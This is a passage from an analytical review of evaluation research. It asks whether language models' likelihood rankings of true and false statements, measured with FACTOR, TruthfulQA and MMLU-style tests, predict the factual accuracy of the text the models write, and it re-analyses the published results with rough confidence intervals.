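$$\frac{\log p(c)}{|c|} > \frac{\log p(c^+)}{|c^+|} - 0.2$$

With natural logarithms, this means the average (geometric mean) probability of the variant's tokens can be at most about 18% below that of the true sentence. The rule is close to the ranking test, but uses a weaker model and no prefix. It removes the false sentences that a language model would most easily rank below the true one, and keeps any that GPT-2 Small ranks above it. FACTOR accuracy therefore measures performance on deliberately hard comparisons, so a score of 58% doesn't mean that a model would rank a false sentence above the true one in 42% of ordinary cases.

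The program chose three of the remaining variants for each item, of different kinds where possible. Muhlgay and colleagues then checked 414 of the Wikipedia variants by hand. They judged 97.6% to be false and 94.0% fluent, but only 87.4% self-consistent. A model can reject a variant that contradicts itself without knowing the fact. For example, if a sentence says a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2017, changing the second date to 2009 puts the divorce before the marriage.

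They built three sets in this way. Wiki-FACTOR has 2,994 items from Wikipedia, News-FACTOR has 1,036 from Reuters articles, and Expert-FACTOR has 236 from long answers to specialist questions in fields such as medicine and law.

### Ranking scores and perplexity

Muhlgay and colleagues tested seventeen base models, with 110 million to 66 billion parameters, from three families: OpenAI's GPT-2, EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Meta's OPT. Larger models generally did better within a family, but the best scores were only 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on expert answers.

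None of the models had been trained on the test documents, yet many scored far above the 25% expected from guessing. Their training data may have included the same facts in other documents. The prefix can also imply the answer. Muhlgay and colleagues suspect this is why all the models did best on news, where the opening of a report gives a lot of information about what follows. So the test measures both how well a model uses the prefix and which facts it learned in training.

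Giving the models search results raised the Wiki-FACTOR accuracy of every GPT-Neo and OPT model tested. After every eight tokens, software used the last 32 tokens to search Wikipedia, excluding the test articles, and put the best match in front of the text. The relative gains in accuracy were smaller than the relative improvements in perplexity that earlier work had found with the same method. Muhlgay and colleagues conclude that retrieval makes models more factual, but they didn't check any text the models wrote with search results, so the evidence covers only ranking.

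Better likelihoods from retrieval do not always lead to better text. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) examines a different method, which mixes the model's next-word probabilities with probabilities from similar passages. Perplexity fell substantially, but human ratings and automatic measures showed no matching improvement in the generated text. The average fell because a minority of tokens became much easier to predict, though most became harder. The evaluations covered the text's general quality rather than its truth, so the result is a reason for caution about FACTOR's retrieval gains but doesn't contradict them.

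Perplexity and FACTOR accuracy mostly rank models in the same order. Muhlgay and colleagues computed perplexity on 300 of the Wikipedia articles and found that it correlated highly with Wiki-FACTOR accuracy, but they also report two pairs of models that the two measures rank in opposite order.

| | Perplexity (lower is better) | Wiki-FACTOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 9.0 | 46.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 10.1 | 46.6% |
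| GPT-J 6B | 7.4 | 53.5% |
| OPT-66B | 7.6 | 57.7% |

The first pair is weak evidence of disagreement, because a gap of 0.3 percentage points is about nine of 2,994 items and could easily be chance. The gap in the second pair is about 126 items. GPT-J 6B, from the GPT-Neo family, predicts Wikipedia slightly better than OPT-66B but more often ranks a false sentence first. Muhlgay and colleagues chose this pair for the writing test. If OPT-66B also wrote more truthfully, then FACTOR accuracy, not perplexity, would have correctly predicted which model was the more truthful writer.

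### The writing test

Each pair in the writing test consists of a true sentence and one of its false variants. For each model, Muhlgay and colleagues took 100 pairs in which the true sentence had the higher length-normalised score and 100 in which it didn't. The model then continued the text from the point where the two sentences first differ. Three samples per pair gave 1,200 texts. They discarded 14.5% of these because the text was badly formed or the "false" sentence didn't contradict the true one, leaving about 1,026.

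How much help the model gets depends on where the true and false sentences first differ. When the false version of the Donne sentence changes the year, the model is given everything up to "Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in" and only has to supply the year. When the false version changes "became", the model is given "After completing his term, he" and could continue with anything in Donne's life. When the false version changes "After" to "Before", the sentences share no opening words, so the model has only the earlier text. These differences probably explain some of the neutral texts.

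Muhlgay and colleagues sampled equal numbers of rightly and wrongly ranked pairs, so for the overall figures they weighted each group by how common it is in Wiki-FACTOR.

| Model | Ranking of the pair | Neutral | True | False | Factual accuracy, T/(T+F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Right | 62.4% | 11.3% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-J 6B | Wrong | 48.8% | 5.4% | 45.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-J 6B | All, weighted | 59.5% | 10.0% | 30.5% | 24.8% |
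| OPT-66B | Right | 54.1% | 21.4% | 24.5% | 46.6% |
| OPT-66B | Wrong | 55.1% | 2.1% | 42.8% | 4.6% |
| OPT-66B | All, weighted | 54.3% | 17.7% | 28.4% | 38.8% |

Within each model, how it ranks a fact predicts fairly well whether it writes about that fact correctly. GPT-J's claims were true about three times as often when it had ranked the fact correctly as when it had not, and OPT-66B's about ten times as often. OPT-66B almost never stated a fact correctly if it had ranked the false sentence higher.

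But even when the models ranked the true statement above the false ones, 70% of GPT-J's claims and 53% of OPT-66B's were false. If a fact had only one true and one false wording, a correct ranking would give the true one at least a 50% chance of being written. That floor doesn't apply here because the models can write many other false claims. For example, a model can rank "became Chief Justice" above "declined the position of Chief Justice" and still write that Donne became a bishop.

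These accuracies are also low because the claims are details from the middle of encyclopedia articles that the models were not trained on. Neither model's score is a fair estimate of its accuracy on well-known facts or when the prompt leaves the topic open.

GPT-J was also no more likely to address a fact when it had ranked the pair correctly. It wrote neutral texts for 62.4% of the pairs it ranked correctly and 48.8% of the others. About one in nine of its texts for correctly ranked pairs stated the fact correctly.

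The ranking could be used as a filter by deleting every claim about a pair the model ranked wrongly. The figures below are calculated from the study's published table and don't appear in the study itself. For GPT-J, the filter would remove about 32% of the false claims and 12% of the true ones, raising accuracy from 24.8% to 30.0%. For OPT-66B, it would remove about 30% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones, raising accuracy from 38.8% to 46.6%. Most of the false claims would remain, because the models ranked most pairs correctly and still wrote many falsehoods about them. The filter would also need the true sentence in advance.

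### Where the gap between the models comes from

OPT-66B had higher FACTOR accuracy than GPT-J and wrote more truthfully, by 14 percentage points. The published table suggests that ranking more facts correctly was not why OPT-66B wrote more truthfully, although Muhlgay and colleagues don't do the following calculation.

Their overall figures are weighted averages, so the weights can be recovered. Let x be the share of pairs that GPT-J ranks correctly. True texts make up 11.3% of its output for rightly ranked pairs, 5.4% for wrongly ranked pairs and 10.0% overall, so

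$$11.3x + 5.4(1-x) = 10.0$$

and x is about 78%. The neutral and false columns give 78% to 79%. For OPT-66B, the three columns give between 79% and 81%. The published percentages are rounded, so these shares are approximate, but the two models clearly had very similar pairwise ranking accuracy.

This is compatible with their FACTOR scores. To pass an item, a model must rank the true sentence above all three variants, so FACTOR accuracy is lower than pairwise accuracy. GPT-J passed 53.5% of items, and on those it failed, it ranked the true sentence above slightly more than half of the variants. The gap of 4.2 percentage points in FACTOR accuracy shrinks to at most three points when each pair is counted separately.

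Now suppose GPT-J ranked 81% of pairs correctly, like OPT-66B, while its texts about rightly and wrongly ranked pairs stayed as they were. The share of true texts would be 0.81 × 11.3% + 0.19 × 5.4%, or 10.2%. The share of false texts would be 0.81 × 26.3% + 0.19 × 45.8%, or 30.0%. Its factual accuracy would then be

$$\frac{10.2}{10.2+30.0} \approx 25\%$$

which is where it started. Even if GPT-J ranked every pair correctly, the same assumption would give it only 30.0%, well short of OPT-66B's 38.8%.

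The opposite substitution closes nearly the whole gap. If GPT-J kept its ranking accuracy and its writing accuracy on wrongly ranked pairs, but matched OPT-66B's writing accuracy on rightly ranked ones, its overall accuracy would rise to about 38%. Almost all of the difference between the models therefore comes from facts that would count as known under both kinds of test. On wrongly ranked pairs, GPT-J was more accurate than OPT-66B, at 10.5% against 4.6%.

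The two models also made false claims about equally often. Overall, 30.5% of GPT-J's texts and 28.4% of OPT-66B's contradicted the fact. OPT-66B was more accurate mostly because it stated the right fact more often, in 17.7% of its texts compared with 10.0% of GPT-J's. It also wrote fewer neutral texts.

This calculation is limited because it counts all correct rankings equally, whether the true sentence won by a narrow or a wide margin. OPT-66B may have ranked the true sentences higher by much wider margins, in which case its likelihoods would contain information about its writing that a count of passes discards. The table doesn't include the margins needed to check this. The calculation also assumes that GPT-J would write as well about newly passed pairs as about those it already passes, and the new pairs might be harder. Still, the difference in pass rates alone does not explain the difference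 in the models' writing.

### How much could be chance

The percentages are based on small numbers of texts. If the discarded texts were spread evenly, each combination of model and ranking has about 256 texts, of which between 96 and 131 address the fact. OPT-66B's 4.6% after a wrong ranking is roughly five true texts.

The sample also includes three texts about each fact. A model that gets a fact wrong in one text may repeat the error in the other two, so three texts can contain little more information than one. Muhlgay and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the ones below are rough calculations under two assumptions. The narrower interval treats every text as independent, while the wider one takes the most cautious case and treats the three texts about a fact as a single observation. The right width should lie between the two.

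| Difference in factual accuracy | Estimate | 95% interval, texts independent | 95% interval, one observation per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J: right minus wrong ranking | 19.5 points | 9 to 30 | 1 to 38 |
| OPT-66B: right minus wrong ranking | 42.0 points | 32 to 52 | 25 to 59 |
| OPT-66B minus GPT-J, rightly ranked pairs | 16.6 points | 4 to 29 | −6 to 39 |
| OPT-66B minus GPT-J, all pairs | 14.0 points | 4 to 24 | −3 to 31 |

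Even under the cautious assumption, the interval for the effect of ranking within a model excludes zero, by a wide margin for OPT-66B and a narrow one for GPT-J. The interval for the difference between the models includes zero under that assumption. The difference is probably real, since its intervals lie mostly above zero, but 1,200 texts covering at most 400 pairs are too few to be sure.

The evidence that a model writes mostly falsehoods even after a correct ranking is also stronger for GPT-J than for OPT-66B. GPT-J wrote true text in 30.0% of these cases, with an interval of about 14% to 46% under the cautious assumption, which is entirely below half. OPT-66B's rate was 46.6%, which could easily be above 50% in a larger sample.

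Some of the uncertainty can't be put into an interval, because Muhlgay and colleagues do not report the sampling temperature, how many people read the texts or how often two readers agreed. False texts can be hard to tell from neutral ones, and more than half of the texts were marked neutral, so a slightly stricter reader could change the accuracies noticeably. If one in twenty of GPT-J's neutral texts about correctly ranked pairs really contradicted the fact, its accuracy on those pairs would drop from 30% to about 28%, and if those same texts all stated the fact correctly, it would rise to about 35%.

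### FACTOR or perplexity as a guide

Muhlgay and colleagues conclude that when perplexity and FACTOR accuracy disagree, FACTOR accuracy better reflects how truthfully a model writes. This is plausible because only FACTOR compares true statements with false ones.

This evidence comes from only one pair of models. The two measures ranked the pair in opposite orders, so they couldn't both be right about which model writes more truthfully, but a worthless measure would have picked the right one half the time. OPT-66B is also eleven times larger than GPT-J, so simply choosing the larger model would have worked as well as FACTOR did. Size might improve writing in ways unrelated to ranking true statements above false ones, and the re-analysis above gives some support to that suspicion.

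GPT-NeoX-20B would have made a useful third model because it scored 58.0% on Wiki-FACTOR, about the same as OPT-66B, with less than a third of the parameters. If FACTOR accuracy predicts truthful writing, its texts should be about as accurate as OPT-66B's. If size matters more, their accuracy should fall clearly between that of GPT-J's texts and OPT-66B's. Muhlgay and colleagues ranked sentences with this model but didn't annotate its writing.

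Perplexity was also misleading in a newer experiment that kept model size constant. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data. They trained some versions normally and others with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example on the model. Each version then wrote articles from their titles, and software checked the claims against Wikipedia.

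On science topics, an average of 56.1% of the normal version's claims were supported, compared with 53.6% for a version with a fairly loose privacy setting. But the private version often had lower perplexity. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that perplexity can't replace fact-checking.

Their result supports only half of the argument for FACTOR. They ran no ranking test, so it is unknown whether such a test would have identified the better version. They also seem to have measured perplexity on articles the models wrote, where a low value may only mean that the prose was predictable, whereas the FACTOR study measured it on articles written by people.

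### Newer models

GPT-J dates from 2021 and OPT-66B from 2022, and both are base models. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the writing test on newer models. The ranking test is easy to repeat because AI21 Labs, which made the benchmark, released the items and a scoring program, but the writing test needs people to read the texts.

Researchers have therefore continued to use FACTOR as a ranking test. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, used it to assess changes to how a model computes its probabilities. They tested models of 7 to 65 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families and scored each item by comparing the likelihoods of its four sentences, as in the original test.

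In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) tested newer base models such as Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on FACTOR. The models typically scored between 60% and 70%, a little above the best 2023 results on Wikipedia. The comparison is loose because Wu and colleagues don't state which FACTOR set they used, and the older models had already reached 68% on news.

Their formula also differs from FACTOR's because it averages the log-probability over the prefix and the sentence together, rather than over the sentence alone. When the options differ in length, this can change which one scores highest, and the result can depend partly on how predictable the prefix is. In the invented Donne figures from earlier, the longer false sentence had a higher average per word than the true one. Adding a 100-word prefix that averages −1.5 per word puts the true sentence ahead, by −1.557 to −1.560.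 If the prefix averages −2 instead, the false sentence is ahead again.

The true sentences in Wiki-FACTOR are copied word for word from Wikipedia, and the false ones are not. Muhlgay and colleagues made sure that the models they tested hadn't trained on these articles, but newer models may well have. A newer model could also score higher, then, because it was trained on the exact wording of the true sentences, and still fail to state the same facts in its own words.

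Wu and colleagues tested for this by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the true sentences for two search models, which they took from public collections of fine-tuned language models. These models pick the sentence that best matches the prefix instead of comparing likelihoods. On items they had originally answered correctly, their accuracy fell to around 30% after the paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues report no such test for the base models, so it is unclear how much of the base models' 60% to 70% accuracy depends on the exact wording.

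Another recent study suggests that FACTOR's close matching of true and false sentences matters a great deal. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) scored separate true and false statements on six topics in eight languages. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Plain likelihood reached 0.725 in English but only 0.55 in Hindi, while guessing would give 0.5. A true statement about an obscure subject can score lower than a false one about a familiar subject simply because its words are rarer.

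Srey and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring each statement twice, once after a description of factual statements and once after a description of non-factual ones, and taking the difference. Word rarity affects both scores, so its effect largely cancels out. The English AUROC rose to 0.778. FACTOR compares two versions of one sentence after the same prefix, which cancels much of the same effect, so its scores provide little evidence of how well likelihood would sort unrelated claims.

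The closest newer work on both abilities is *The Future of Facts* (2026), which compares how often a model answers a factual question correctly with how well it classifies statements of the same fact as right or wrong. A model can classify a statement well or badly for reasons that don't affect the likelihood it assigns to the statement, so the results can't replace a repeat of the FACTOR experiment.

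## Comparisons across many models and question sets

The FACTOR experiment compared the writing of only two models, GPT-J 6B and OPT-66B. The better ranker, OPT-66B, was also eleven times larger. Two models are too few to show whether models that rank statements better generally write true statements more often. Several studies have each scored between six and 36 models in two or more ways on the same questions, but most of them show the models a list of possible answers, which changes what the scores measure.

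A ranking test on full statements scores each statement without listing the alternatives in the prompt. If the prompt does list the options, the evaluator can compare the likelihoods of the full options, compare the probabilities of their letters, or have the model write its choice. Even when the model writes its choice, it only has to pick an answer from the list. A study that compares letter probabilities with written choices therefore gives only indirect evidence on whether a model's ranking of statements predicts the truth of what it writes when no options are given.

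### Ranking and writing on TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its 817 questions have popular wrong answers, such as superstitions or sayings taken literally. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks.

In the main task, the model writes a short answer without seeing any options. Judges then decide whether the answer is truthful, which means that it makes no false claim, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful. The truthfulness score is T + N, whereas the FACTOR study uses T/(T+F). A model that wrote 20 true, 30 false and 50 neutral answers would be 70% truthful, although 40% of its claims would be true.

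The benchmark also has two ranking tests, called MC1 and MC2, in which the model writes nothing. For MC1, the evaluator computes the likelihood of one true answer and several false ones after the question, and the model passes if the true answer scores highest. MC2 uses several true answers as well as several false ones, and the score is the true answers' share of the total:

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_i p(\text{true answer}_i \mid q)}{\sum_i p(\text{true answer}_i \mid q) + \sum_j p(\text{false answer}_j \mid q)}$$

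The MC2 score has the same form as T/(T+F), but it includes only the wordings on the list. Suppose two true answers have likelihoods of 0.04 and 0.01, and two false ones have 0.03 each. If MC1 uses the first true answer, the model passes, but its MC2 score is 0.05/0.11, or 45%.

Lin and colleagues tested four families of models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Within a family, larger models generally did worse at both writing and ranking answers. No model ranked the answers significantly better than chance. Lin and colleagues took the agreement between the two tasks as evidence that the judges and decoding settings had not caused the size trend in the written answers.

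So within model families, larger models were worse at both ranking and writing true statements, which is unusual. This shared trend doesn't show that the ranking score could predict which of two equally large models writes more truthfully.

### Size and the kind of fact

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) found in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* that larger models wrote more factually. They tested five base models that had 126 million to 530 billion parameters and were trained on the same text. Each model continued short prompts such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath," and software compared the continuations with Wikipedia.

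One of their measures is the share of named people, places and other entities that don't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. With random sampling, it fell at every step up in size, from 63.7% for the smallest model to 33.3% for the largest. A second, stricter measure is the share of texts that the Wikipedia sentences directly support, and this rose from 0.9% to 11.8%. Greedy decoding gave better figures at every size and much the same trend, apart from a small dip in the second measure between 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. (Lee and colleagues also propose a sampling rule of their own, factual-nucleus sampling.)

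Both measures are crude, since a true statement about somebody the article doesn't mention counts as an error. To check them, Lee and colleagues had people fact-check 200 continuations. The measures correlated strongly with one expert's judgements, at 0.81 for supported texts and −0.77 for entity errors. When the expert's labels were combined with those of two ordinary annotators by majority vote, the correlations weakened to 0.47 and −0.46.

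Lee and colleagues attribute the contrast with TruthfulQA to the kind of knowledge tested. Their prompts test facts about particular subjects, while TruthfulQA tests what they call conceptual knowledge, where misconceptions are common. This fits with how models learn, since a model that gets better at predicting internet text will give a higher probability to a widely repeated misconception such as "You can't teach an old dog new tricks". Few people repeat a wrong symptom of lung cancer in the same words, so on that subject better prediction mostly makes true statements more probable.

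The difference matters when choosing a model by its ranking score. In 2021, choosing the model with the higher TruthfulQA ranking score would often have meant choosing the smaller model in a family, while Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the larger one writes more accurately about encyclopedia subjects. The two studies used different models, and Lee and colleagues ran no ranking test, so nobody has shown this reversal within one set of models. The possibility is still a good reason to test ranking on the same kind of facts that the model will write about.

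Larger models no longer tend to score lower on TruthfulQA. By 2025, the highest-scoring models were mostly the most capable ones, and scores rose with size even among recent base models.

### The flaw in TruthfulQA's options

Lin and colleagues included many paraphrases in TruthfulQA's lists of reference answers to help judges recognise different wordings. The MC1 options come from these lists, so several false options may express the same misconception. A model that sees all the options can reject the ones that resemble each other and pick the odd one out. This is impossible in the original MC1, where the evaluator scores each answer without showing the model the others, but many later evaluators put all the options in the prompt.

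Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that this strategy alone could produce a high score without the questions. The benchmark's makers then released a version with one true and one false answer per question, similar in form and length where possible. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on the new version, and they concluded that models had not been exploiting the flaw much. This is fairly weak evidence, because guessing gives 50% with two options and at most about 20% with the usual five or six, so scores should rise even if the paraphrases had been helping some models.

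The new version of TruthfulQA has problems too. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*). On questions held back from training, it was right 83% of the time on the new TruthfulQA, 39% on MMLU (a large set of exam questions with four options) and 41% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version with ten).

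These results mean that the true answers differ from the false ones in wording or style, but not necessarily that ordinary models use those differences. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Still, hiding the options from the model may not solve the problem, because the wording that lets a trained classifier identify the true answer could also raise or lower the likelihood the model assigns to that answer. A model could then rank answers well partly because it has learned how test writers phrase true answers, which would not help it write true statements.

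### Ten models on the same questions

Testing whether two measures rank models in the same order requires giving the same models the same questions under both measures. Lyu, Wu and Aji did this in *Beyond Probabilities* (2024) with ten open models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and Mistral families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and Belebele, a reading test whose answers are in a given passage.

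Lyu and colleagues scored each model by the likelihoods of the full options, by the probabilities of the option letters and by the answers it wrote. The prompt listed the options for both likelihood measures. In the written answers the paper prints, the model also chooses from a list, so the third measure tests written choice rather than free generation. The paper doesn't report how closely the measures agree on the order of the models, but this can be calculated from its published accuracies. The figures below are Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means two measures put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

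| Question set | Full-option likelihood and written choices | Letter probability and written choices |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Belebele | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.05 | 0.82 |

Someone choosing models by how they ranked the options would have chosen nearly the same ones as someone reading their written answers on MMLU and Belebele, but the rankings would have been no help on TruthfulQA. LLaMA-2-7B-chat wrote the correct choice on TruthfulQA more often than any other model, in 60.5% of cases, but its likelihood score of 27.0% was the second lowest.

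Part of the reason is that every model does badly on TruthfulQA's ranking test, and the likelihood scores are too close together to show which model writes better. Seven of the ten lie between 27% and 30.2%, not far above guessing, and with 817 questions, chance alone can move such a score by about three points either way. The written scores range from 12.6% to 60.5%. Among the LLaMA-2 base models, the written score rose from 21.3% at 7 billion parameters to 57.0% at 70 billion, while the likelihood score rose only from 27.9% to 30.2%.

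Two measures can rank models in the same order and still disagree on many individual questions. Lyu and colleagues counted how often the option with the highest likelihood was the one the model chose in writing. On MMLU, the share ranged from 23.9% to 71.6% across models. LLaMA-2-70B came first by both measures, but its two answers matched on only 62.6% of the questions. The rankings can agree because the questions a model gets right only by likelihood are largely offset by those it gets right only in writing. An evaluator could use likelihood scores on MMLU to choose among these ten models, but would often be wrong in using likelihoods to predict which option a model would choose in writing.

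### When the first letter contradicts the answer

Evaluators normally read letter probabilities at the first token of the reply, but an instruction-tuned model may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer. The letters then have little probability at that position, and the most likely letter may not be the one the model goes on to choose.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens in six instruction-tuned models. They asked each question ten times with the options in a different order, used greedy decoding and had a trained classifier work out which option the written reply chose. These are their results on MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter:

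| Model | First token and text differ | Accuracy of written choice | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama-2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

The two measures gave different answers for the smallest Llama-2 model on half of the questions, but its accuracy differed by only six points between them. Both measures ranked the six models in the same order, so here again a score that was often wrong about a model's individual answers still ranked the models correctly.

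The first-token score makes the weaker Llama-2 models look further behind than they are, but refusals can have the opposite effect. Llama-2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so its written score there was zero, although a first-token score could still be computed from the probabilities of the answer letters. On survey questions about public issues, where refusals were common, its first token and text differed in up to 66.2% of cases. Those questions have no right answers, so they don't measure factual accuracy.

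*Look at the Text* (2024) found that when the presentation of a question changed, the written answers of instruction-tuned models changed less than their first-token answers, except in Mistral, where the two usually matched. A letter score that shifts with the question's layout contains extra noise, which would weaken its correlation with any other measure, including measures of truthful writing.

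None of this applies directly to a ranking test on full statements, because that test doesn't depend on how a reply begins. Wang and colleagues note this limit and call for studies that compare the likelihoods of full answers with the text the model writes.

### Large differences in level

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) found that 36 instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, scored much lower on average when judged by full-answer likelihoods than by their written choices. For the likelihood score, they appended each candidate answer to the prompt and took the one with the highest log-likelihood as the model's choice. For the written scores, the models saw the options and either gave only a final answer or could reason first. The table shows the averages.

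| Question set | Likelihood | Written, answer only | Written, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.9% | 59.4% | 62.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 21.1% | 38.0% | 44.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.2% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| GPQA | 25.9% | 32.3% | 31.8% |

Reasoning explains little of the gap. On MMLU, written choices with reasoning scored 22 points higher than likelihood scoring, and those without reasoning scored 19.5 points higher. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that likelihood scoring misses much of what the models can do. The scoring formula may account for part of the gap, though, since changing the formula alone shifted GPT-3's accuracy by more than twenty points in tests by Holtzman and colleagues.

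The gap went the other way in Lyu and colleagues' results on MMLU, where nine of the ten models scored higher by full-option likelihood than by written choices. The average difference across all ten was about six points. Five of the ten were base models, which often don't answer in a usable form, while all 36 models in the newer study had been trained to follow instructions. Comparing a base model's likelihood score with a chat model's written score could therefore produce almost any result.

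The difference in scores wouldn't matter for choosing a model if every model lost the same number of points. The averages can't show whether they did, so they are evidence of how well likelihood measures a model's ability, but not of how well it ranks models.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also show that the method of scoring written answers can change the order of the models. They asked models to end with "Final answer:" and a letter, then compared a program that searches for this pattern with a language model that judges whether the answer is right. Human readers agreed with the judge on 97.5% of 3,212 answers. On multiple-choice questions, the pattern-matching program placed Qwen-3 32B about 18 places too low among the 36 models. If a study finds that a model's ranking and writing results differ, the cause may be the program that reads the answers.

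### Removing the options

In the studies by Lyu, Wang and Gisserot-Boukhlef and their colleagues, the model could always see the right answer among the options when it wrote. Chandak and colleagues removed the options and used a second language model to compare each free answer with the reference answer. They checked this grading against people who graded 800 answers to each of two question sets. The second model agreed with the human graders about as closely as two human graders agreed with each other.

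They also tested likelihood without visible options, the closest equivalent to a ranking test on full statements. They gave Qwen2.5-7B problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and checked for each problem whether the likelihood test and the written solution gave the same result. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.07 for likelihood without options, 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice, and 0.97 or more for the automatic comparison of free answers.

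The likelihood test gave almost no information about which problems the model would solve. But this result comes from a single model, and mathematics is a hard case for likelihood. When writing, a model can work through a problem step by step, whereas the test measures the likelihood of the final answer straight after the question. Simple facts, such as a person's year of birth, need no working out, so the link could be much stronger for them.

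Chandak and colleagues then compared 17 models' multiple-choice scores with their scores on free answers. They used only questions that make sense without the options and have a single right answer: 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Several models ranked differently when they had to write their own answers. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM and Llama-4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond, while some small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini rose.

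With 126 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about nine points, so many of the smaller changes on GPQA-Diamond could be chance. Chandak and colleagues found some of them statistically significant, however. They suggest that the commercial models rose because their developers optimise them for chat, where nobody supplies a list of options. Both scores come from answers the models wrote, so the changes show the effect of seeing the options, not of likelihood scoring.

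*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that six chatbots ranked in the same order by accuracy with and without answer options. The chatbots, all with web search, answered questions about same-day BBC reports in six languages. On one day in April 2026, they answered the same questions with five options and with none, which gave 850 pairs of answers. They were right in 86.9% of cases with options and in 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the order was the same under every grader.

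Guessing accounts for only some of the drop. If a chatbot knew 70.7% of the answers and guessed evenly among the five options for the rest, it would score about 76.6%. The remaining ten points must have another cause. The options may have helped the chatbots rule out wrong answers, search for the right thing or see what kind of answer was expected.

The stable order is less surprising given how widely the chatbots' scores vary. In the main two-week test, which was multiple choice throughout, they ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Suzgun and colleagues also compared two kinds of written answer, so their result supports using multiple choice to rank chatbots but provides no evidence about likelihood.

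### Models of similar strength

When models differ widely in general ability, almost any two sensible tests will rank them similarly, because stronger models do better on both. Most real choices are between models of similar ability, such as two versions of the same model, where differences in general ability do much less to make the tests agree.

Lyu and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Ten models form 45 pairs on each question set, or 90 across MMLU and Belebele. The figures below are again calculated from the published accuracies.

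| Difference in written accuracy | Pairs | Full-option likelihood gives the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points or more | 76 | 74 (97%) |
| Less than 5 points | 14 | 11 (79%) |

Likelihood did a little worse on the close pairs but still ordered most of them correctly. The sample is small and each model appears in many pairs, so the 79% figure is very uncertain. The written score may also put some close pairs in the wrong order, especially on Belebele, which has only 900 questions per language. On TruthfulQA, the two measures agreed on 21 of the 45 pairs, disagreed on 23 and tied on one, which is about what chance would produce. GPT-J and OPT-66B had nearly equal pairwise ranking accuracies there, but their writing accuracies were 14 points apart.

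For models that are close in strength, the choice of scoring method can matter more than the differences between the models. Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models that have the same architecture and two billion parameters each, and differ only in their training text. One setup didn't show the model the options, scored each full answer by its raw likelihood, and counted correct answers. The other showed the model a lettered list of options and averaged the probability it gave to the right one. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages, ranked first in one setup and last in the other. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

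The rank correlation of −0.6 between the two setups is a Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. Six models form 15 pairs, so the two setups agreed on 3 pairs and disagreed on 12. This limits how well they can predict writing. Suppose somebody ordered the six models by the factual accuracy of their writing, with no ties. On each of the 12 disputed pairs, exactly one setup would match that order, so these pairs add nothing to the sum of the two setups' correlations with writing. The 3 undisputed pairs can add at most 3/15 for each setup. If τ_A and τ_B are the two correlations with writing, then

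$$\tau_A + \tau_B \le \frac{6}{15} = 0.4$$

The two setups' correlations with the writing order can't average more than 0.2. If one setup predicted that order perfectly, the other's correlation with it would be −0.6. Ranking accuracy therefore can't predict truthful writing in both setups, and an evaluator would need to know in advance which one to use.

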